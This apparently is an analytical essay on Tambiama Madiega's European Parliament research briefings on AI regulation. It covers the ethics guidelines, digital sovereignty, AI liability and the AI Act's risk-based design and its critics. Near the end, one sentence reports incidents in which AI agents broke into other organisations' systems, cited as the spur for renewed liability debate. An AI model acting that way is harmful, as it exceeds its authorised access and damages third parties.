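# Tambiama Madiega's briefings on AI regulation for the European Parliament, 2019–2025

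## Madiega's role and how to read an EPRS briefing

Tambiama Madiega is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which is part of the European Parliament. Between 2019 and 2024 he wrote a series of papers on artificial intelligence for the Parliament's members and their staff. In those years the European Union went from voluntary ethics guidelines on AI to a binding general law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Madiega wrote the EPRS briefing on the act and revised the briefing as the bill advanced. For a time he also signed the Parliament's public page tracking the bill.

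In the biography he supplied for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's page *Tambiama Andre Madiega*, Madiega gives his specialities as e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, and intellectual property, and mentions a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence. He doesn't list AI, but the page is undated and may be old. His legal background fits the papers, which deal mostly with who owes which duty to whom and much less with how the technology works.

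The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) says in its slides *AI and Parliaments* that it answers to individual members, helps the Parliament's committees with scrutiny, and acts as a think tank whose publications anyone can read. Most of Madiega's title pages also name the Members' Research Service, the part of EPRS that works for individual members. His first readers were therefore politicians and assistants who had to vote on or amend a technical bill and had little time to study it. Outsiders read the papers too. For example, an Italian banking-law site hosts a copy of his 2024 briefing on the AI Act.

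The standard EPRS disclaimer on these papers describes them as background material for members and staff, makes the content the "sole responsibility of its author(s)", and warns readers not to take any opinions in them for an official position of the Parliament. Since the disclaimer allows for the author having opinions, it is fair to treat a judgement that is not attributed to anyone else as Madiega's. This calls for some caution, because an in-house analyst presumably writes to a house style and under editors.

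### How the EU makes a law

For most EU laws, only the Commission can make a proposal. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend the proposal and must agree on the final text. In the Parliament, a committee does the detailed work. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and leads the talks, while the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the proposal. The full Parliament votes to set its negotiating position, and the Council sets its own. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must each approve that text before it becomes law.

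The AI Act took a little over three years to pass through these stages. The Council adopted its position in December 2022. The Parliament followed in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Madiega's tracking page, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Position on the AI Act* (2023) that the main dispute ahead would be over police use of real-time biometric identification (recognising people from live footage, for instance by their faces). Negotiators met in June, July, September, October and December, and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. According to a later version of the tracking page by Madiega's colleague Maria Niestadt, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Parliament adopted the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions,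 the Council endorsed it in May, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July.

The date on a briefing therefore matters. Anything Madiega wrote before December 2023 describes a draft, usually using "would", and the drafts differed. In November 2021, for example, he reported a planned ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) that covered only public authorities. A year later the Council's text extended the ban to private companies, and the final law covers them too.

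Lawyers call non-binding guidance soft law and enforceable rules hard law. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019, are soft law, so a company that ignores them breaks no rule. In 2021 the Commission proposed hard law, the AI Act, under which national authorities could order a system off the market and fine its provider. *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2019) set out possible EU action ranging from soft-law guidance through technical standards to legislation. The AI Act proposal also included some soft law, since it encouraged codes of conduct through which providers of lower-risk systems would voluntarily apply the high-risk requirements.

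### The kinds of paper

EPRS publishes in several formats, some of which give the author more room for his own views than others. The ideas paper gives the most, because it proposes EU initiatives as well as describing a debate. Madiega's only ideas paper in this area is *Digital sovereignty for Europe* (2020), on Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. It closes with a table of 24 possible initiatives. One column lists the institutions responsible for each, and another, headed "What should be done?", requires the analyst to recommend, or at least suggest, specific actions.

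A legislative briefing has a much tighter format. It appears in the series "EU Legislation in Progress", and EPRS reissues it as the bill advances. A box at the top lists the committees, the rapporteurs, the proposal's reference number and the next step in the procedure. The text covers the background, the contents of the proposal, the opinions of advisory bodies and any contributions from national parliaments. Other people's opinions have their own sections, under headings such as "Stakeholder views" and "Academic and other views", but there is no section for the author's. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) first appeared in November 2021, and further editions followed under the same title and document number in June 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

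Because EPRS reissues these briefings, the date on a web page can mislead anyone citing them. The EPRS blog page for Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* is dated 18 November 2021, but its text is the fourth edition, from September 2024, and describes a finished law. The reliable date is the one on the briefing's own title page.

"At a Glance" notes run to about two pages, and EPRS often times them to an event. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) prepared members for that June's plenary vote. A few months earlier, Madiega had written *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023), on systems such as ChatGPT. Notes this short leave little room for argument, and the opinions in them tend to be like the one in the ChatGPT note's summary, that lawmakers "need to strike a delicate balance" between deployment and safeguards. That sentence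 isn't credited to anyone else, so it counts as Madiega's view, though hardly anyone in Brussels would have disagreed with it.

An in-depth analysis has more room for legal assessment. In *Regulating facial recognition in the EU*, Madiega and Mildebrath (2021) review the existing EU rules on privacy, data protection and discrimination before turning to the AI Act proposal. Their own conclusion is that legal uncertainties would remain even if courts stretched the existing rules to close gaps in protection. On whether to ban the technology outright, they report that some people want a ban, without taking a position themselves.

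Ordinary briefings on a theme allow something similar. Madiega and Van De Pol (2022), in *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*, discuss schemes in which companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. They list the benefits, then warn in their own voice that companies could misuse the schemes and that the schemes need a suitable legal framework. In December 2023, Madiega (2023) wrote *Generative AI and watermarking*, a briefing on marking AI-made content so that people or software can recognise it. According to the summary on the European Parliament's page for the briefing, current methods have "strong technical limitations and drawbacks". Neither judgement implies a position on what the law should require.

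The publications least like the ideas paper are the tracking page, which records a bill's stages and each institution's position, and the occasional collection of statistics. For example, *AI investment* (Madiega and Ilnicki, 2024) compares countries' spending on AI and ranks the United States first and China second.

The main papers on AI that name him as author are these:

| Date | Paper | Kind | Author |
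|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence* | Briefing | Madiega |
| July 2020 | *Digital sovereignty for Europe* | Ideas paper | Madiega |
| September 2021 | *Regulating facial recognition in the EU* | In-depth analysis | Madiega and Mildebrath |
| November 2021 (later editions to September 2024) | *Artificial intelligence act* | Legislative briefing | Madiega |
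| June 2022 | *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* | Briefing | Madiega and Van De Pol |
| March 2023 | *General-purpose artificial intelligence* | At a Glance note | Madiega |
| June 2023 | *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* | At a Glance note | Madiega |
| December 2023 | *Generative AI and watermarking* | Briefing | Madiega |
| April 2024 | *AI investment* | Statistical note | Madiega and Ilnicki |

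This is not a full bibliography. As the Act moved into implementation, Madiega's colleagues took over at least some of the work. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a note from June 2025, explains when the law's duties take effect. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) draws on a 2022 EPRS publication, evidently Madiega and Van De Pol's briefing on the same subject.

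### Telling his view from other people's

The quickest way to tell Madiega's own recommendations from those he reports is to check whether he attributes them to anyone else. Two consecutive sentences in the 2020 ideas paper provide an example. In the first, he writes that "there is a strong case for adopting hard EU law" on, among other things, the transparency of decision-making systems. He attributes this view to nobody else, so it is his own recommendation. In the next, which begins "Experts also call for", he reports other people's recommendation to reform the EU's liability rules.

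Nearly everything of interest in a legislative briefing is reported from other people. In the September 2024 edition, Madiega writes that "critics called for amendments" to the Commission's proposal, including a new definition of an AI system. He doesn't endorse the criticism, so it would be a mistake to quote him as wanting the definition changed. The mistake is easy to make because a briefing that lists five objections to a bill in a row reads like an argument against it.

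The test has limits, as two cases in the ideas paper show. The body of the text attributes the call for liability reform to "experts", but the closing table lists it under "What should be done?" as a plain instruction to amend the rules. By then Madiega has more or less adopted it. Conversely, he suggests, apparently on his own account, that the Commission could consider adapting the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, to make it friendlier to AI innovation, but the endnote cites an article on that question by Gérot and Maxwell. He probably found the idea in their work and thought it worth considering.

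His verbs help to show how strongly he supports a proposal. In the table entry on the General Data Protection Regulation, he tells the EU outright to amend the law to introduce guidance for sectors such as health, but only to "assess the opportunity" of amending it to suit AI innovation. In the running text, he writes that a compulsory cybersecurity certificate "would be a step forward", which is effectively a recommendation. Phrases like "there are calls to" are weaker, because they report a view without identifying who holds it, and on their own they are not evidence of what Madiega thinks.

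It is sometimes unclear whether Madiega is giving his own view or reporting someone else's. In the first edition of the AI Act briefing, he writes that since existing laws "appear insufficient" to deal with the risks of AI, the Commission proposes new ones. This could be his own finding or a paraphrase of the Commission's reasoning. The second seems more likely given the wording, and the phrase is gone from the introduction of the September 2024 edition. Both editions also describe the Parliament as "leading the EU-level debate" on AI, again without citing anyone else. That is praise for the Parliament from its own research service, so it is worth discounting a little.

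Madiega's choice of sources, and how he presents them, can also shape readers' views. When he cites a study by the Centre for Data Innovation on what the AI Act would cost European business, he adds in brackets that the centre represents large online platforms, then immediately reports that economists disputed the figures. He states no opinion, but most readers will doubt the estimate. It would be easy to read too much into this, because he also labels another critic of the bill, the Big Data Value Association, as "industry-driven", and telling a member of parliament who is behind a number is part of an analyst's job.

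## From voluntary ethics to binding law and digital sovereignty, 2019–2020

Madiega's September 2019 briefing covers the voluntary Ethics Guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on AI had published that April. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that more than 500 people commented on a draft. They disagreed sharply on some points, such as whether the guidelines should cover worries about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

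The guidelines define AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust enough not to cause harm by accident. They set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. For each requirement, the group wrote questions for developers to work through. According to Smuha, the group did this to keep the guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise".

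At least one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, thought the process had gone wrong anyway. In Science|Business' *EU struggles to go from talk to action on artificial intelligence*, he complains of "ethics-washing that is slowing down the path to regulation". He counted 26 direct representatives of industry in the group and only four ethicists.

### The 2019 briefing

The complaints in Madiega's briefing are more practical. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, he lists four problems that stakeholders had found in putting the guidelines into practice:

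- The wording is unclear.
- The guidelines don't rank their principles. A hospital whose diagnostic software would be more accurate with more patient data, for instance, can't learn from them whether accuracy or privacy comes first.
- No regulator checks whether anyone follows the guidelines.
- National governments were starting to go their own ways. Madiega points to France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom, which was still a member of the EU.

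He then suggests that the EU could clarify the guidelines, develop technical standards and certificates for ethical AI based on industry schemes, or legislate. The ideas for legislation included a law on the transparency of decision-making systems, perhaps with its own regulator, and rules for health care and facial recognition. Better drafting could fix the unclear wording and the missing ranking, but it could not provide an enforcer and could do little about diverging national rules. Those last two problems are therefore stronger reasons to legislate.

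Inside Privacy quotes Madiega as writing that binding instruments could "translate ethical rules into hard law", which the AI companies with the most influence in the EU would then have to follow. Such a law would be narrower than the AI Act the EU later passed, which bases most duties on what a system is used for rather than on how influential its maker is.

Madiega wrote "could" in the briefing and "there are calls for" in his summary, but readers have made the briefing sound firmer than it is. The law firm Akin Gump told its clients that the paper was itself "calling for certain actions", including binding law on transparency. Madiega did not recommend hard law on the subject until the ideas paper of July 2020.

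### The case for digital sovereignty

The July 2020 paper *Digital sovereignty for Europe* covers much more than AI. Madiega defines digital sovereignty as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world" and says it includes both protective measures and "offensive tools" to encourage innovation. He worries that Europeans are losing control over their data, their capacity to innovate, and their ability to make and enforce laws online.

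His most concrete evidence is about cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power from a provider. According to the research firm Gartner, Amazon had 47.8% of worldwide cloud infrastructure sales in 2018, Microsoft 15.5%, Alibaba 7.7%, Google 4% and IBM 1.8%. Together these five companies, none of them European, had 76.8% of the world market, but the figures don't measure the market within Europe. Madiega also cites an estimate that 92% of the data produced in the Western world was stored in the United States and only 4% in Europe. Where data was stored and who owned the provider mattered to European governments partly because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that gives American law enforcement wide powers to obtain foreigners' data.

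He writes that the EU lagged behind the United States and China in private AI investment, though he gives no amounts, and that companies and the public used AI less in Europe than in the United States. He credits Europe with a world-leading AI research community. The problem with 5G mobile networks was reliance on Chinese equipment. EU governments had warned that depending too much on one supplier would create a security risk and leave networks exposed if deliveries stopped.

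Madiega groups his proposals under three "building blocks": a framework for data, a trustworthy environment, and changes to competition and regulation. The closing table of 24 initiatives follows the same order. Five are about data and investment, including a European cloud and public-private partnerships in AI. Twelve, half the table, are about making technology trustworthy, whoever builds it, and cover areas such as cybersecurity certificates, privacy, liability and facial recognition. The last seven are about competition, tax and coordination between regulators.

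Trustworthy AI is supposed to serve both purposes in Madiega's definition. Rules on transparency, for example, protect Europeans from opaque systems, including foreign ones. The competitive benefit depends on buyers coming to prefer products that meet EU standards. If they do, European companies that have built to those standards from the start should gain on American and Chinese rivals. This idea was already official policy. According to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), the Commission's vice-president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe".

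This argument has a gap, because EU rules bind everyone who sells in the EU, and an American company that complies can advertise the same trustworthiness as a European one. Madiega's precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which other countries have partly copied and some multinationals apply worldwide. That is good evidence that EU rules spread, but not that they help European companies sell more.

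A September study by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) estimated that EU action on AI ethics would raise economic output in every sector by 0.6% to 3.3% by 2030, depending on the sector and the policy chosen. These forecasts depend on the modellers' assumptions about how customers respond to trust.

### Objections to the concept

Madiega mentions opposition to digital sovereignty only in an endnote. There he writes that critics thought the concept rested on "faulty assumptions", and cites Tyson Barker's article in *Foreign Policy*, "Europe Can't Win the Tech War It Just Started". He doesn't explain what the assumptions were.

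Two months earlier, Bauer and Erixon had made a fuller version of the opposing case in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, a study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. They argue that politicians were using the word "sovereignty" for at least four aims: defending European values, controlling what happens online, helping European industry, and improving cybersecurity. These aims can conflict, because a government that cares about security may want the best available product, while one that cares about industry may want the European product even if it is worse.

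Their larger worry is protectionism. They argue that most of the economic benefit of a technology goes to the places that use it, so making foreign technology harder to get would hurt Europeans first. Smaller countries would suffer most, because France and Germany were driving the agenda and have more diverse economies. They also doubt that independence is achievable, citing a projection that the EU's share of the world economy will fall to about 9% by 2050. A shrinking share should make Europe rely more on technology from elsewhere. They instead recommend a deeper single market, in which European companies can grow large enough to compete.

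The study was supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies that would lose from the policies it criticizes. Its claims therefore need checking, but the point about vagueness doesn't depend on who paid for the study. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty*, examined 180 EU web pages that used the term "digital sovereignty" and came to much the same view. They quote Madiega's definition among others and find that EU institutions disagree on whether digital sovereignty is something the EU already has or something it wants. Unlike Bauer and Erixon, they want the EU to have more of it.

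The charge of vagueness fits Madiega's paper. He doesn't say how much independence would be enough, or in which technologies, so nobody could use his definition to check whether Europe had achieved it. Burns (2025) notes in *Salvaging European Technological Sovereignty in a Trump 2 World* that the term still had no definition in European law.

Madiega partly answers the charge of protectionism, although he doesn't cite the ECIPE study. His definition expressly includes innovation "in cooperation with non-EU companies", and most of his 24 initiatives would treat European and foreign companies alike, but a few would not. For example, he suggests that the EU consider a task force to identify strategic industries in which it could limit foreign investment and relax its state aid rules. The charge applies much more to proposals like that one than to privacy or liability law.

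The argument has continued, but European leaders now worry that the US government could cut off digital services to extract concessions, according to Foreign Policy's *Europe Is Decoupling From U.S. Tech* (2026). Sceptics reply that the EU has mostly produced rules. Brussels Signal's opinion piece *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026) calls regulatory power "merely the power to regulate technologies built by others".

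### What became of the initiatives

Several of the initiatives in Madiega's paper later became law, but this doesn't show that the paper caused them, because he was partly collecting proposals already in circulation. The Commission was already preparing a digital services act when he wrote, and a privacy bill he wanted finished was stuck in the Council. The outcomes are a better test of how well he judged where legislation was heading than of his influence on it.

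Madiega wanted common EU rules on the transparency of decision-making systems, and the AI Act supplies some. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk systems can ask for an explanation. Many other decision-making systems fall outside these duties. In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package known as the AI omnibus, which "thinned" the act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

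Madiega called it "paramount" to finish revising the e-Privacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The revision failed, and the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the bill.

Madiega tentatively suggested making the GDPR friendlier to AI. The Commission came to support the idea, and in November 2025 it proposed amendments that would make it easier for companies to use personal data to develop AI. Its proposal does not mean that the Parliament and the Council agree.

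Madiega recommended changing the liability rules for online platforms and making platforms more accountable. The Digital Services Act of 2022 did much more to increase accountability than to change liability. It added duties on handling complaints, on advertising and, for the largest platforms, on assessing risks to society. It largely kept the principle that a platform isn't liable for users' illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act.

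Gatekeepers are platforms so large that other businesses can hardly reach customers without them. Madiega suggested that the EU "explore the opportunity" of setting rules for them in advance, instead of punishing abuses afterwards. The Digital Markets Act did this in 2022, and in 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under it. ECFR's *Get over your X*, a paper arguing for less dependence on American technology, describes a scenario in which a US administration declares that the companies won't pay. If that happened, Europe's dependence would also undermine its power to regulate.

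How strongly Madiega worded a proposal did not predict whether it would pass. The revision he called paramount failed, but the gatekeeper rules he only wanted to explore became law within about two years.

### AI liability

Madiega had also marked liability for reform in the 2020 table, and the Commission made two proposals on it in September 2022. One became law, and Madiega covered the other in a legislative briefing.

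Madiega (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence liability directive* that a victim who sues under ordinary fault-based law usually has to prove the damage, the defendant's fault, and that the fault caused the damage. Under product liability law, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Either can be nearly impossible when it is hard to reconstruct why an AI system did what it did. It was also unclear whether software counted as a product under the existing product liability directive from 1985.

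The new Product Liability Directive settles that question by covering software, including AI. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for victims to prove one. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky, who builds software himself, thinks the directive matters more to small software makers than the AI Act does.

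The AI liability directive would have helped with fault-based claims instead. If a delivery drone injured a passer-by after its operator ignored the instructions for use, the victim would have to show that the operator had breached a relevant duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the drone's behaviour, and that this behaviour caused the injury. The court would then presume that the breach had influenced the drone, though the operator could rebut this presumption. The victim would not have to explain how the system worked internally. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court found the link between the breach and the drone's behaviour excessively difficult to prove.

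Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty. Madiega reports that the Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof fully because it feared this would hamper innovation.

Madiega reports objections that the proposal was too weak and that it was too strict. BEUC, the main European consumer association, argued that victims would still have to prove fault, which the opacity of AI makes impossible in practice. The disclosure rule partly addresses this, but only for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wanted liability without fault for both high-risk and general-purpose AI. Industry groups expected higher insurance costs and less innovation. Legal scholars warned that national judges would interpret "reasonably likely" in different ways.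 Madiega does not indicate in the briefing whether he thought this was the right reform.

According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's tracking page for the bill, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Between the announcement and the withdrawal, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The new product liability rules don't fill the gap left by the withdrawal. For instance, someone rejected for a job by a biased recruitment system has suffered no injury or property damage, and must rely on national law without the help of the presumption.

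A July 2025 study for the Parliament found both texts inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended liability without fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The question came up again in the Parliament in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and that one Green member wanted it to cover harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. According to Madiega's 2023 briefing, the Commission had already answered that argument by saying that the AI Act is meant to reduce the risk of harm but has no provisions for compensating people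 who are harmed anyway.

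## The AI Act's risk-based approach and its critics, 2021–2024

The AI Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. The same image-recognition technique can sort holiday photos, which brings no new duties, or identify people at a border, which brings many. In the first edition of his legislative briefing, Madiega explains that the Commission modelled the act on EU product-safety law, under which makers of toys or medical devices must show that a product meets legal requirements before they sell it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had four levels of risk:

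- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the practice. An example is a system that exploits people's mental disabilities to steer them into harmful behaviour.
- High risk: providers may sell the system, but only after it meets a set of requirements and passes a conformity assessment. Software that ranks job applicants belongs here.
- Limited risk: people must know what they are dealing with. A chatbot, for instance, must not pass for a human.
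- Minimal risk: no new duties. Spam filters are the usual example.

A system can be high-risk in one of two ways. It can be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a car, or a safety component of such a product. Or it can be intended for use in one of eight areas listed in an annex: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

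The risk levels can overlap. By September 2024 Madiega had renamed the third level "transparency risk" and explained that its duties apply whether or not a system is also high-risk. Both sets of duties would therefore apply to a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, using patterns it has learned from past hiring decisions. Under the act as passed in 2024, the company first has to check whether the software is an AI system. It is, because it infers from the data how to produce a recommendation. The company then has to check whether the act bans what the software does. The act doesn't ban ranking applicants, but it would ban a feature that guessed their political opinions from their faces.

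Employment is one of the eight areas, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Madiega describes a "filter" that exempts systems posing no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify. The filter never exempts a system that profiles people, which in EU privacy law means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, so software that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

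The company must then meet the requirements on risk management, testing, training data, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. For example, it would need to check whether the past decisions favoured men, and make sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and post-sale monitoring plans match that documentation. If the software passes, the company can give it the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and enter it in an EU database.

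After the sale, the company must keep monitoring the software and correct any problems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's page *Article 43*, software that keeps learning after sale doesn't need one for changes that the company determined in advance and documented. The employer must also tell its workers and their representatives that it uses such a system.

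The bans already apply, but the duties for high-risk systems don't bind the company yet. The 2026 AI omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like this one, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The omnibus also amended the article on conformity assessment, so some details may differ by then.

### The 2023 and 2024 editions

In the June 2023 edition, published as the trilogues began, Madiega describes the positions of the Council and the Parliament alongside the Commission's proposal. In the September 2024 edition, he replaces both positions with a description of the final law. The later edition is the better source for what the law requires, but the earlier one is more useful for finding out what each institution wanted.

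The overview on the first page of the earlier edition wrongly dates the Council's position to December 2021. The section on the legislative process gives the correct date, December 2022.

Madiega changed his account of the critics much less, mostly by putting it into the past tense. As a result, the September 2024 edition has several pages of objections to the 2021 draft, followed by a final text that had already met some of them. He doesn't say which objections the final text met.

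The clearest difference between the editions is in the bans, which went from four in the Commission's proposal to eight in the final act. The four new ones cover:

- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race or religion
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
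- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Parliament had asked for all four in 2023, often in a stronger form. For example, it also wanted to ban predictive policing based on location, but software that forecasts burglaries by district is still legal. The lawmakers widened three of the original bans too. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies, the ban on manipulation is no longer limited to "subliminal" techniques, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people now protects those in a difficult social or economic situation.

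Some academics had wanted the Commission to be able to extend the list of banned practices by itself. Lawmakers kept that power for themselves and used it in the omnibus to add two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### What counts as AI

The Commission first defined AI as software made with any technique on a list. The list included machine learning, systems based on logic or stored knowledge, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods. The Big Data Value Association complained that this definition would cover even the simplest search, sorting and routing algorithms. The complaint was reasonable, since a delivery company's route planner is an optimisation program. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU wanted a definition limited to high-risk applications. Ebers and colleagues,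 scholars from the Robotics and AI Law Society, expected legal uncertainty and over-regulation, and asked for exemptions for research and open-source software.

Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group behind the Ethics Guidelines, worried instead that the definition was too narrow. Madiega reports that she and her co-authors warned that some systems outside it could still harm people's fundamental rights. A crude formula, for example, can unfairly deny someone a benefit just as an AI system can. They wanted the act to cover every computational system used in a high-risk area, whether or not anyone would call it AI.

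The industry groups' objection matters less than it seems, because the route planner would have been a minimal-risk system with no new duties. The definition matters mainly in the high-risk areas, where Smuha and her colleagues have the better argument about harm. The best reply to them is that a simple formula that fits on one page is easy to inspect, and the Commission had justified a special law for AI partly on the grounds that AI is opaque.

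The Council proposed dropping statistical approaches from the list, while the Parliament preferred the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The final act follows the OECD, defining an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Madiega notes that lawmakers did not intend this to cover simpler traditional software. The critics who found the definition too broad therefore got most of what they wanted, including an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research and lighter duties for some open-source models. Lawmakers left the exact boundary between AI and traditional software to Commission guidelines.

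### Who decides what is high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, any system meant for a listed use was automatically high-risk. The European Enterprises Alliance wanted the category to depend on measurable harm instead. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, also disliked fixed categories but wanted every operator to assess its system's impact case by case. A fixed list is predictable and hard to evade, though it catches trivial tools along with dangerous ones. Case-by-case judgement can be more accurate, but only if the assessor has no stake in the result.

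The Parliament proposed in 2023 that a listed system should count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant risk", and this became the filter for listed systems. According to Madiega, a system can be left out of the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already done, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

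The provider makes the initial judgement. Ebers and colleagues had already objected that the draft let providers decide whether their own systems were high-risk, and the filter gives providers more room to do so. The exception for profiling limits the harm, since many of the systems that worry people most, such as those for hiring or credit, evaluate individuals. The Commission has since drafted guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

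### Self-assessment and private standards

The most serious objection Madiega reports came from the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who warned that most providers could declare their high-risk systems compliant more or less as they pleased. Smuha and her co-authors suggested exploring whether an independent body should assess some of these systems before use.

The briefing gives little space to the case for self-assessment, which is that providers know their systems best and outside assessors with the right skills are scarce. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, warned against overly strict conformity requirements. Regulators provide a further safeguard. Madiega explains that national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can inspect source code and order a system off the market. These powers deter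 only companies that expect to be inspected.

Lawmakers largely kept self-assessment. In seven of the eight listed areas, including employment and law enforcement, the provider assesses itself. Madiega's September 2024 edition gives biometrics as the example of a field where a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, takes part. But the text of the act on the European Commission's page lets a biometrics provider choose self-assessment if it has applied the harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available. The provider needs a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied the standards only in part. Once suitable standards exist, outside checks could become less common even for biometrics.

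The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It could therefore still adopt the suggestion by Smuha and her colleagues, but it is not required to.

The standards were also in dispute. The act sets general requirements, and private European standards bodies write the technical detail. A provider that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Ebers and colleagues thought this gave too much power to bodies with no democratic oversight. They argued that consumer and civil rights groups could not influence the drafting, and that nobody could challenge a standard in court after its adoption. They wanted the act to state the binding rules, such as which forms of algorithmic discrimination are illegal, and leave only the details to the standards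 bodies.

A law can require a provider of hiring software to look for bias in its data, but someone has to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, and that is a political question as well as a technical one. But members of parliament are badly placed to write test procedures for software, and the EU has used private standards for other products for years. Small companies accepted the standards system and asked for a bigger say in it.

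The final act kept the arrangement. Madiega points out that the Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. This provides some democratic control, but objecting to a standard after it has been drafted is a much weaker power than writing the rule.

### The right of redress

The 2021 proposal gave people harmed by AI no role in its enforcement. Ebers and colleagues objected that individuals and civil rights groups could not complain to a market surveillance authority or sue a provider for breaking the rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar point, and the consumer association BEUC asked for collective redress. The main counterargument appears in Recital 170 of the final act, which states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI has harmed. A rejected applicant, for instance, can rely on discrimination law, though without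 the help that the withdrawn AI liability directive would have given.

The Parliament pressed for a right to complain and a right to an explanation, and the act includes both. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rules may complain to the market surveillance authority, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the same wording from the July 2026 text, so the omnibus did not change this right. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* calls the act's rights limited compared with those in other EU laws, such as the GDPR.

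Under the article, the authority must take a complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the complainant isn't entitled to a ruling or compensation. The act also gives individuals no right of their own to sue a provider for failing to meet its requirements. BEUC did better, because the act amends an EU directive to let consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches.

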